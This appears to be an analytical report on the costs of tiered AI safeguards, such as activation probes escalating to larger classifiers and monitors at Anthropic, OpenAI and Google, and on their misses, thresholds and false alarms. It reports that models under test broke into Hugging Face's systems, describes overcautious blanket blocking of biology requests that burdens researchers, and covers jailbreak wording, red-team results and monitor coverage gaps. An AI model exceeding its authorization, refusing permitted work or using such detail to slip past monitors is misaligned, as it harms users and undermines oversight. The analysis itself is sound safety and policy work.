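# The Economics of Applying Expensive AI Safeguards to Only Part of User Traffic

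## How providers check some requests more closely than others

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help growing a pathogen or breaking into a bank's network, but some users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past this training. Companies that offer the models to the public therefore add automatic safeguards outside the models. Most of these are classifiers, programs that take in text or some trace of a model's internal activity and return a score for how risky it looks.

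An accurate classifier is usually a language model, so running one on every request is expensive, and nearly all requests are harmless. Providers therefore commonly run a cheap screen on all traffic and send only the requests it flags to a more expensive check, which can be a bigger classifier, a reasoning model or a human reviewer. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this.

The natural unit to check is the exchange, which is one user request together with the model's reply, because some jailbreaks can be recognized only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A classifier given only the reply would label it harmless.

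### One request, step by step

When a student asks Claude, Anthropic's model, how certain bacteria form spores, the model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token of its answer (a word or part of one). The computer would normally use these numbers once and discard them. An activation probe is a small classifier that multiplies them by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a risk score, which takes almost no extra computation. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the probe averages its score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not set it off. The system then compares this average with the escalation threshold.

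If the probe's score is below the threshold, the student gets an answer without further checks. If it is above, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier, and stops the reply if the result is too high.

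Anthropic tested a probe that sends some exchanges to a second, more expensive classifier on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The test was a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live exchanges without affecting them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier (the escalation rate), and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal (the refusal rate). So about 109 of every 110 exchanges that got the expensive check were cleared. According to NeuralTrust, a vendor of AI security software, a similar pair now protects the newer Claude Opus 5 against misuse for hacking.

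A provider canSend a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a request for exploit code may go to the older and weaker Opus 4.8, while an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning gets no answer. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious.

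Human reviewers mostly get involved later, and they judge accounts more than single replies. Under OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account that reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cyber risk may go to deeper automated review and "in certain cases, manual review". OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply a stricter blocking setting or ban it.

### Misses and false alarms

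Safeguards of this kind make two sorts of error. A miss is a harmful exchange they let through. A false alarm is a harmless exchange they block, delay or send to a weaker model. The table shows where 100,000 exchanges might end up. The row totals follow from rates Anthropic measured on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, but the split between harmful and harmless exchanges is made up for illustration.

| Path of the exchange | Harmful | Harmless | All |
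|---|---|---|---|
| Not escalated, answered | 2 | 94,498 | 94,500 |
| Escalated, cleared, answered | 2 | 5,448 | 5,450 |
| Escalated, blocked | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| All | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Prevalence, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 20 in 100,000 here, or 0.02%. Recall, the share of harmful exchanges that the safeguards catch, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Of the four misses, the cheap screen failed to flag two, and the expensive check wrongly cleared the other two. Since the cheap screen passes only 18 of the 20 harmful exchanges to the expensive check, recall could not exceed 90% even if that check were perfect.

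The bottom row of outcomes contains 34 false alarms, which are a tiny fraction of the harmless traffic but two thirds of everything the system blocked. When harm is this rare, even a very good classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. The 5,448 harmless exchanges above the bottom row count as false alarms only if the users had to wait for the verdict.

A published refusal rate includes both harmful queries refused correctly and harmless ones refused by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues report that 0.05% of all queries were refused. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the same figure as the refusal rate for harmless queries. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the refused queries were harmless.

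If the provider lowers the escalation threshold until the cheap screen sends 10,000 exchanges to the expensive check instead of 5,500, the screen might catch one of the two harmful exchanges it had missed. The expensive check would then run 4,500 more times, 4,499 of them on harmless exchanges, and would wrongly block a few of those. Raising the threshold saves checks and spares some harmless users, but it lets more harmful exchanges through.

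Outside tests of two OpenAI models illustrate the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering safe ones, though they used prompts written for testing rather than customer traffic. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model, which OpenAI released in July 2026, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's test of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 82.9% of high-risk prompts were refused and 95.3% of safe ones were allowed. The share of harmful requests that got through fell by half, from about 34% to 17%, while the share of safe requests refused rose from 1% to nearly 5%. OpenAI also retrained the model between the two versions, so stricter safeguard settings can explain only part of the change.

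Unlike a new threshold, a better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind Claude Fable 5's classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests that ended up with a weaker model by about 85%.

### Why the first step can be wrong so often

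If Anthropic's probe refused everything it flagged, it would turn away about one request in eighteen. To bring that down to 0.05%, Anthropic would have to raise the threshold until the probe flagged only the highest scores. A weak classifier's scores are too rough for that, and many harmful exchanges would fall below the threshold. A screen that only escalates avoids this problem because, when it flags a harmless exchange, the provider pays for one run of the expensive check and the user usually notices nothing. Anthropic compares escalation to passing a request up to a manager.

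The first threshold can be set to catch known attacks, and the second to limit how often ordinary users are refused. In an earlier version of the system, which used a small language model as the first screen, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag "the vast majority" of the examples in their records of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. About 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. They set that classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

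This two-step version held up about as well against attackers as running one large classifier on all traffic, and it used much less compute. Red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in it, or 0.00878 per thousand attempts, and two in the large classifier, or 0.00885 per thousand. But the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction, because the counts are so small and the target questions and bounties changed between the trials. Expert attackers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks (single strategies that work on most of a set of forbidden questions) for the two-step version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

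### Screening for a topic and screening for harm

OpenAI and Anthropic had different ideas of what a cheap first screen should detect. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its first screen tested only whether content was related to biology. If it was, the content went to a reasoning model, which placed it in a taxonomy ranging from general science to weapons work and determined whether the user could see it.

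In the system card for that product, OpenAI says it set the screen's threshold to find at least 95% of biology-related content. On a test set that resembled production traffic, the screen found 96.0% of it, and 73.7% of what it flagged was biology. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a harder set of past failures and borderline cases, where it caught 83.8% of the dangerous content and 64.7% of its flags were correct. The 96% is the share of biology content the screen found, not the share of dangerous requests that reach the second step. The 4% it missed may have contained no dangerous requests or many, and someone with bad intentions has more reason than a student to disguise the subject.

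OpenAI uses the same arrangement more widely. Its main expensive check is a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy along with the content and judges whether the policy allows it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained the model by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. Because the policy is an input, OpenAI can change the rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. But reasoning takes too much time and compute to apply to everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers, tuned for high recall, to find relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content.

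Safety Reasoner also makes mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that it got 52.2% of cases fully right on an internal test that applied several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every label matched. The scoring is strict, and the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary traffic, but sending an exchange to the expensive check does not guarantee a reliable verdict.

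Anthropic trains its probe to detect harm from the start. The company trains its classifiers on examples generated from a list of rules, under which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemical weapons. It trains its Fable 5 classifiers to sort hacking requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign.

Whether the cheap first screen looks for a topic or for harm affects who gets checked. A topic screen repeatedly sends a biology student's questions to the expensive check, and the escalation rate cannot fall far below the share of traffic that concerns the topic. But a topic is easier to recognize than an intention, and the provider need only update the second step when the rules change. A harm screen can avoid sending the student's questions to the expensive check, but it relies on the weakest classifier in the system for a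 difficult judgment.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches had become more similar by 2026. Starting with the models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI has also used activation classifiers, some to recognize topics and some to detect that the model may be about to give a harmful answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which in practice is close to a topic screen with no second step.

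### Checks that hold up the reply and checks that run alongside

An expensive check can run before the user sees the answer or while the work continues. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI's activation classifiers trigger a check before the user sees the full answer. When the activity inside the model looks suspicious, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The text then either resumes or stops for good. Harmless users have to wait when their text is paused.

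In other cases OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the reply isn't delayed and the company can still step in afterwards. The monitor it added for Astra also works this way. It checks the model's own conduct, for example whether an AI agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete, and can pause or end the task if it detects something serious. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, may get to review a paused action before continuing, but a task run through the API, the interface for software developers, stops. OpenAI accepts that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

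How much a delay in checking requests matters depends on the harm. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to make a biological weapon would need help many times, so banning them after the third or fourth request may be early enough. But if the harm is a deleted database, the data would already be gone by the time the check finished.

Coverage is the share of traffic that at least the cheap screen checks, and it can be incomplete for technical reasons. For example, OpenAI does not apply the new monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, an older interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

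### A threshold set in private

The escalation threshold determines which exchanges get the costly protection and which get only the cheap kind. It also determines much of what the provider spends on checking, while people outside the company bear much of the harm when the checks miss something. Whether a provider will choose a sensible threshold on its own is therefore an economic question, and outsiders have little information to judge the answer.

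For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the recall of each step and the target behind its threshold. A year later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gave recall only for the system as a whole, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, on a test set of deliberately difficult cases. The card's section on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI withholds the rest partly because attackers could use it, which is a fair reason. Anthropic has published an escalation rate for one model over one month, but Cunningham and colleagues give the target for their earlier cheap screen only as "the vast majority" of known attacks. An escalation rate of 5.5% could be generous or far too low, depending on how many harmful exchanges are in the other 94.5%, which never reached the expensive check.

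## The compute cost of checking

The escalation rate also largely determines what a two-step safeguard costs to run. The provider pays for the cheap screen on every exchange and for the expensive check only on the exchanges that the screen escalates, so its average cost per exchange is

c1 + e × c2

where c1 is the cost of screening one exchange, e is the escalation rate and c2 is the cost of one expensive check. A provider that ran the expensive check on everything would pay c2 each time. Screening first is therefore cheaper whenever c1 is less than (1 − e) × c2. If the screen costs a third as much as the expensive check, it saves money until it escalates two thirds of the traffic.

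### Four Anthropic systems

Cunningham and colleagues give enough numbers to test the formula. In their earlier two-step system, a small language model screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a second classifier. The screen used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier. If the second classifier uses 100 units of compute per check, screening uses 33 units per exchange and the second classifier adds an average of 10, for a total of 43. The screen accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share they report.

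So most of the money went on the cheap screen. Escalating less would have saved little. With the same screen, the total would have been 39 at an escalation rate of 5.5% and 33 with no escalation.

Anthropic then replaced the small language model with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic in the production test. This reduces the total from 43 to 5.5, in line with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the reduction came from the screen's lower compute use. A screen that used no compute but still escalated 10% of traffic would have brought the total down to 10, and the lower escalation rate reduced it from 10 to 5.5.

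The table shows four systems that Anthropic built one after another. Compute use is relative to the first system, vulnerability rates come from red-teaming, and refusal rates come from production traffic.

| System | Model it guarded | Relative compute cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
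| One large classifier on every exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a large classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The second system used 50% more compute than the first because a larger model read the replies. Compute use then fell by a factor of about 40, for two reasons. The newer large classifier is more efficient, which accounts for a factor of about 2.3. By the formula, its compute use would be about 64 if it ran on all traffic (27.8 divided by 0.433, or 3.5 divided by 0.055, from the last two rows), compared with 150 for its predecessor. Running it on only 5.5% of traffic accounts for the other factor of 18.

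Cunningham and colleagues write that the newer large classifier alone cut costs threefold, which would put its cost at 50 instead of 64. Rounding may explain some of the gap, since "a third" and "10%" are approximate. Exchange length may also explain some of it. A classifier's cost grows with the number of tokens it reads, and a long exchange gives the probe more chances to cross the threshold, so 5.5% of exchanges could easily hold 7% of the tokens. That would reconcile the last row with a cost of 50, but not the row above it, where the screen's 77% share works only if the large classifier costs about 64. Counting tokens instead of exchanges would make the formula more accurate for real bills.

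The vulnerability column is weaker evidence than the cost column. The last system's rate is based on a single serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the first system's on 13 in 695,000. The 95% confidence interval for the last system runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the first system's rate. Red-teamers also found four jailbreaks that got the first system to answer every target question in reasonable detail, and none that did so on the last. But at the first system's rate, they would have found only about one such jailbreak in the last system's 198,000 attempts, so finding none is not surprising. Anthropic made its safeguards about 40 times cheaper without any visible loss of protection, but it is still uncertain whether protection improved. The last system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, and the compute figures don't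 include the burden of those refusals.

The 3.5 in the last row means that the system uses 3.5% as much compute as an older safeguard, the first system in the table. It is easy to misread as 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude, because Cunningham and colleagues label the column "relative compute overhead" and give it in percent. They also cite an overhead of 23% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. If the first system in the table added about 23% to the compute of the model it guarded, the last one would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, since the first system was a later version of the one Sharma and colleagues tested, and the models being guarded also changed.

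### Why a probe costs so little

An ordinary classifier is a language model that has to read the conversation from scratch. For each token, it does about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model). Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with four billion parameters, which needs about 8 billion operations per token.

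A probe doesn't have to process the text itself because it uses activations the served model has already computed. In the same example, the served model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that covers every layer weighs about 188,000 activations, which takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the small classifier needs. The served model has 27 billion parameters and does roughly 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation.

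Reading extra layers takes so little compute that Anthropic's probe can read all of them, and probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, attacks got past the best probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than the small language model it later replaced as the screen, and almost as well as the large classifier. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, but that matters less for a screen that only escalates requests rather than blocking them.

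The probe also makes different mistakes from a classifier that reads the text, which is why Anthropic averages the two scores. On the recorded exchanges, using a probe first and the large classifier only when needed stopped more attacks than using the large classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. If the probe adds no compute, a hundredfold saving means escalating 1% of exchanges. In production the probe escalated 5.5%, so the saving over running the same classifier on everything was eighteenfold. Compute savings on a test set can therefore differ widely from those on live traffic.

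When the screen uses almost no compute, the safeguard's total compute depends much more on the escalation threshold. With the small language model as the screen, doubling the escalation rate from 10% to 20% would have raised the total by 23%, whereas doubling it from 5.5% to 11% with the probe doubles the total. An additional escalated exchange uses the same amount of compute in either system, but in the newer one the threshold determines almost all of the safeguard's compute.

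### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for a different risk. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect hacking requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe reads a single layer in the middle of the model and is applied only to the prompt, so the cost figures exclude checking replies. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini products, but the published figures come from test sets.

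Google's system has two thresholds for the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, and the system treats those above the upper one as attacks without checking further. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier. The probe's score alone is therefore sometimes enough for a refusal, which is never the case with Anthropic's probe.

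Kramár and colleagues compared the options on a weighted average of misses and false alarms across nine measures. Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and the probe they chose had an error of 2.64% while using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Combining the two gave a lower error than either alone, although the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap.

It is harder to tell how much the combination costs, because the paper contains three figures that do not obviously agree:

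- In the caption to their main chart, Kramár and colleagues say that 8% of prompts go to Flash.
- In an appendix on the same setting, they put it at about 3%.
- In the introduction, they say that a combination of probe and Flash beats Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost.

If the probe were free and all prompts were the same length, escalating 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. Escalating 3% would cost about a thirty-third as much, and escalating 2% would cost a fiftieth.

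Prompt length could explain much of this gap. The long harmless prompts in the test sets average more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attack prompts have fewer than 10,000, so one long prompt can cost as much to check as 90 short ones. If the probe settled most of the long prompts by itself, the 8% that went to Flash could account for only 2% of the cost. The one-fiftieth figure may also describe a cheaper setting than the 8% figure, which belongs to the setting with the fewest errors. Neither explanation shows why one setting has escalation rates of both 8% and 3%. The paper does support the looser claim that Flash checks fewer than a tenth of the test prompts and the system costs a small fraction of running Flash on all of them.

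Google's escalation rate on live traffic could be quite different from the rate on the test sets, because the number of prompts that fall between the two thresholds depends on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts. More than a third of the test prompts were attacks, whereas attacks on a public service are rare.

The Gemini results also show that more checking can make a system worse. Past the best setting, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error rate, because Flash's wrong answers began to replace correct ones from the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive checker, gave worse results than Flash at every level of spending, even though Kramár and colleagues counted its reasoning tokens as free.

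The formula leaves out the cost of building the probe. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the memory of their chips. They avoided most of this expense by designing probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. A provider has to pay for probe training again with each new model, because a probe depends on the activations of the model it reads. A classifier that reads only text is easier to reuse.

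### OpenAI's 16% and 20%

OpenAI has published two percentages, ten months apart. In October 2025, it wrote that the share of total compute going to safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. This compute was used to run Safety Reasoner on customer products. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and uses a lot of compute to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are. Some products also need more checking than a chat does. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step as they are generated.

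The second percentage comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" (inference is running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). The monitoring looks for misconduct by the models themselves, such as unauthorized access or data theft. It covers all tool use by Astra, as well as tool use during training and evaluations by models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was unreleased at the time, so the 20% applies to OpenAI's internal work, not customers' requests. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially by workload.

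This system has more than two steps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The cost formula extends naturally to

c1 + e1 × c2 + e1 × e2 × c3 + …

where e1 is the share of cases that the first step passes on, e2 is the share of those that the second step passes on, and so on. A later step can be extremely expensive if few cases reach it.

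The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what the most thorough kind of check costs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of what the agents had done. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That is around $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for analyzing other files. A provider that ran a $300 review on one case in 100,000 would add 0.3 cents to the average cost of a case, and reviewing one in 1,000 would add 30 cents.

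The 20% is a share of the compute used to run the monitored models, but some coverage got this denominator wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes the figure correctly and then treats it as a fifth of an entire computing cluster. If a cluster has 100 units of compute and 50 of them run monitored models, monitoring takes another 10, or a tenth of the cluster. Even if a cluster did nothing except run and monitor such models, monitoring would take only a sixth of its compute, because every 100 units of monitored work need 20 units of monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so nobody outside the company can work out the real fraction.

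The 16% and 20% figures are not evidence of an increase. If the "total compute" of 2025 included the safety reasoning itself, then by the same arithmetic 16% of the total was 19% of everything else, which on the same traffic would be almost the same compute burden as 20%. The two figures also cover different traffic, and one is a maximum while the other is a typical value.

| Figure | Share of what | Which traffic |
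|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (Cunningham and colleagues) | Cost of an earlier Anthropic safeguard | Customers' requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| About 2% (Kramár and colleagues) | Cost of running Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier on every prompt | Test prompts about hacking and other subjects |
| Up to 16% (OpenAI, 2025) | Total compute, in some launches | OpenAI's products for customers |
| Roughly 20% (OpenAI, 2026) | Inference compute being monitored | Internal training, evaluations and use of Astra |

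These figures have different baselines, so ranking them would not show that Google is the most frugal or OpenAI the most careful. Anthropic and Google compare one safeguard with another, so their percentages would look just as good if the older safeguard had been very wasteful. OpenAI compares safeguards with the work they guard, which is closer to what is needed for budgeting, but its later figure concerns agents that use tools over long tasks. Monitoring those agents means reading the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events, which is far more than checking a customer's question about chemistry involves.

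Comparing providers would require each one's overhead on customers' requests, broken down by type of risk. The closest figure is the estimated 0.8% overhead for Anthropic's probe system, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring well beyond the original internal workloads. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI describes the compute cost as substantial, which is too vague for comparison.

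### What the percentages leave out

An overhead figure measures computation, but not what else the provider could have done with the accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. An extra check costs little more than electricity when some accelerators would otherwise be idle, but when all of them are busy, it displaces other work, and its real cost is the value of that work.

Suppose a customer pays $1.00 for a task that uses 50 cents' worth of compute, and safeguards add 20% to that compute. The safeguards cost 10 cents in the accounts. But if the provider is turning customers away for lack of accelerators, the same chips could have done a fifth of another task and earned 20 cents. If the task used only 25 cents' worth of compute, the accounting cost would fall to 5 cents, while the lost revenue would stay at 20 cents. The more profitable the provider's service, the more the accounts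 understate what checking costs it during a shortage.

Applying this to a real company requires knowing its profit margin on inference and how often its accelerators are full. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published those numbers alongside its overhead figures, and the other evidence on scarcity is indirect. Hall and Thompson describe how METR's team had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for higher token limits during its investigation, and the limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Large-scale checking evidently needed capacity that OpenAI had not set aside for it, though companies also limit usage for other reasons. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and does not expect a profit before 2030. A company would be unlikely to do that if it expected its chips to sit idle, but plans for future spending are weak evidence about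 how busy its accelerators are now.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost of the new monitoring on to customers, so the money would have to come from OpenAI's margins or its research budget. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The 20% figure does not account for these delays, although the security work probably caused more of them than the monitoring did.

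Alerts can cause further delays. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If a pause leaves 1,000 accelerators idle for an hour, the company loses 1,000 accelerator-hours, even if the probe that raised the alert used little compute.

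The average delay for customers is much shorter, but it is unevenly spread. If an expensive check took one second and held up the reply, an escalation rate of 5.5% would add about a twentieth of a second to the average exchange. One exchange in 18 would wait the full second, and the rest would not wait at all.

Checks that run after the reply avoid that delay. They can also lower the opportunity cost, because they can run when demand is low and accelerators are free. A check that must finish before the user sees the answer needs an accelerator immediately, even at the busiest time of day. At those times c2 is highest but the harm from a miss is unchanged, so a provider that adjusted its threshold to balance the two would escalate least when traffic was heaviest.

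## The cost of flagging harmless requests

When an expensive check clears a harmless exchange, the provider pays for compute and the user may wait a moment. A false alarm also denies the user an answer, and some users then complain or move to a competitor. Suppose each expensive check costs a tenth of a cent, so 5,500 checks per 100,000 exchanges cost $5.50. If those exchanges produce 34 false alarms, as in the earlier illustration, and one false alarm in 100 drives away a customer worth $200 in profit, the provider loses another $68 on average. If each false alarm also wastes ten minutes of a user's time, valued at $60 an hour, users lose time worth $340. These prices are invented, but compute would still be the smallest of the three costs if each check cost ten times as much.

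Flagging a harmless request can also hurt people besides the provider and the customer, because some of the most valuable work looks dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A provider that blocks a project like that gives up one customer's fees, but patients may go without a treatment.

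### From 0.38% to 0.05%

If a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day and refuses 0.05% of them, it refuses 5,000 a day. Some of those refusals are correct, so fewer than 5,000 of them are false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for the original Constitutional Classifiers. At that rate, the same provider would turn away 38,000 requests. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In its summary, Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which would exclude anything Claude already refused, whereas Cunningham and colleagues treat it as the whole refusal rate.

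The choice of baseline matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the probe system's 0.05% is a drop of about a third. More than nine tenths of the fall from 0.38% therefore came before Anthropic changed the design, perhaps because of different thresholds or traffic. The later switch to a probe as the screen raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, or by more than a third. On 10 million exchanges a day, that is 1,400 more refusals a day.

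These figures cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards on more subjects, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so the rate per exchange may be much lower. If each session had 20 exchanges and flags fell at random, flagging 0.05% of exchanges would affect 1% of sessions, and flagging about 0.26% would affect 5%. In practice flags cluster, because a flagged request stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

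Even a low rate of false alarms is noticeable in long tasks. If an AI agent takes 200 steps and each step has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, false alarms will interrupt about one task in ten.

### Who gets the false alarms

The average refusal rate over all traffic is a poor guide to the rate for any one profession. If security researchers and life scientists sent 1% of all exchanges and received all the refusals, an average rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of their exchanges were refused. Anthropic calibrated several of its classifiers on ordinary conversations from WildChat, and a threshold that rarely affects the average user could still affect a virologist every day.

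The companies acknowledge this unevenness but don't give rates. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect "high fallback rates" (a fallback is a switch to a less capable model) and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. OpenAI says its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some life scientists.

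Many of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This decision gave other users earlier access to the model but mainly disadvantaged biologists.

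A company's definition of a false positive can also leave some flagged harmless requests out of its error count. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the range it is meant to block. Virology and drug design are inside that range because they could be misused, so a vaccine researcher's harmless request that goes to a weaker model is not counted. The reduction of about 85% in biology fallbacks in August 2026 mainly helped people other than these researchers. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic applies the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, and says that life-science research still goes to its Opus models.

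There is less evidence about the effect of language. The published production rates are single averages, so they cannot show whether someone writing in Hindi is refused more often than someone writing in English. Measuring this would require samples of harmless exchanges in each language, with enough from each profession to separate the effect of language from that of profession.

### What each response costs a harmless user

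| Response to a flag | What a harmless user loses |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer, unless rewording the request works |
| Switch to a slower reasoning model | Time, and the style of the model the user chose |
| Switch to a less capable model | Some quality, which may be hard to notice |
| Pause for review | Time, or the whole task if nobody is there to approve it |
| Suspended access | All work with the model, possibly for days |

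A refusal does little harm when a person can reword the question, but it can ruin an automated task. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models operate a computer, tasks scored zero whenever the safeguards intervened. On most other benchmarks, an Opus model finished the task in those cases, which preserved some of the task's value.

Anthropic's results also give a rough idea of how much value a less capable model loses. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos solved 60.9% of tasks and Fable 55.8%, so the safeguards may have kept Fable from solving about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could have. Chance could explain part of the gap, since Anthropic reports standard errors of about four points on a similar benchmark.

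An outside test of the earlier Fable 5 is consistent with this. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the pass rate was 22.0% overall and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of switching models.

Users can also pay directly for a false alarm. If a Fable classifier stops a reply partway through, Anthropic charges for the tokens processed up to that point, and charges separately for the Opus reply if the user has switching turned on. To make repeated attacks more expensive, it also charges for some requests blocked before any output. This applies only to its classifiers for biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and AI development, where it says false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not on that list,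 which implies that false alarms are more common there.

A suspension can affect people who never triggered a flag. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke a business's access to its most capable cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business labels each of its users with a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organization can lose access, so a mistake about one user could shut down a product that thousands of people use. The page refers to a seven-day period before access returns, unless an appeal succeeds.

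One false alarm can also lead to more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly flags would then get more refusals on later work.

### How users reacted to rerouting

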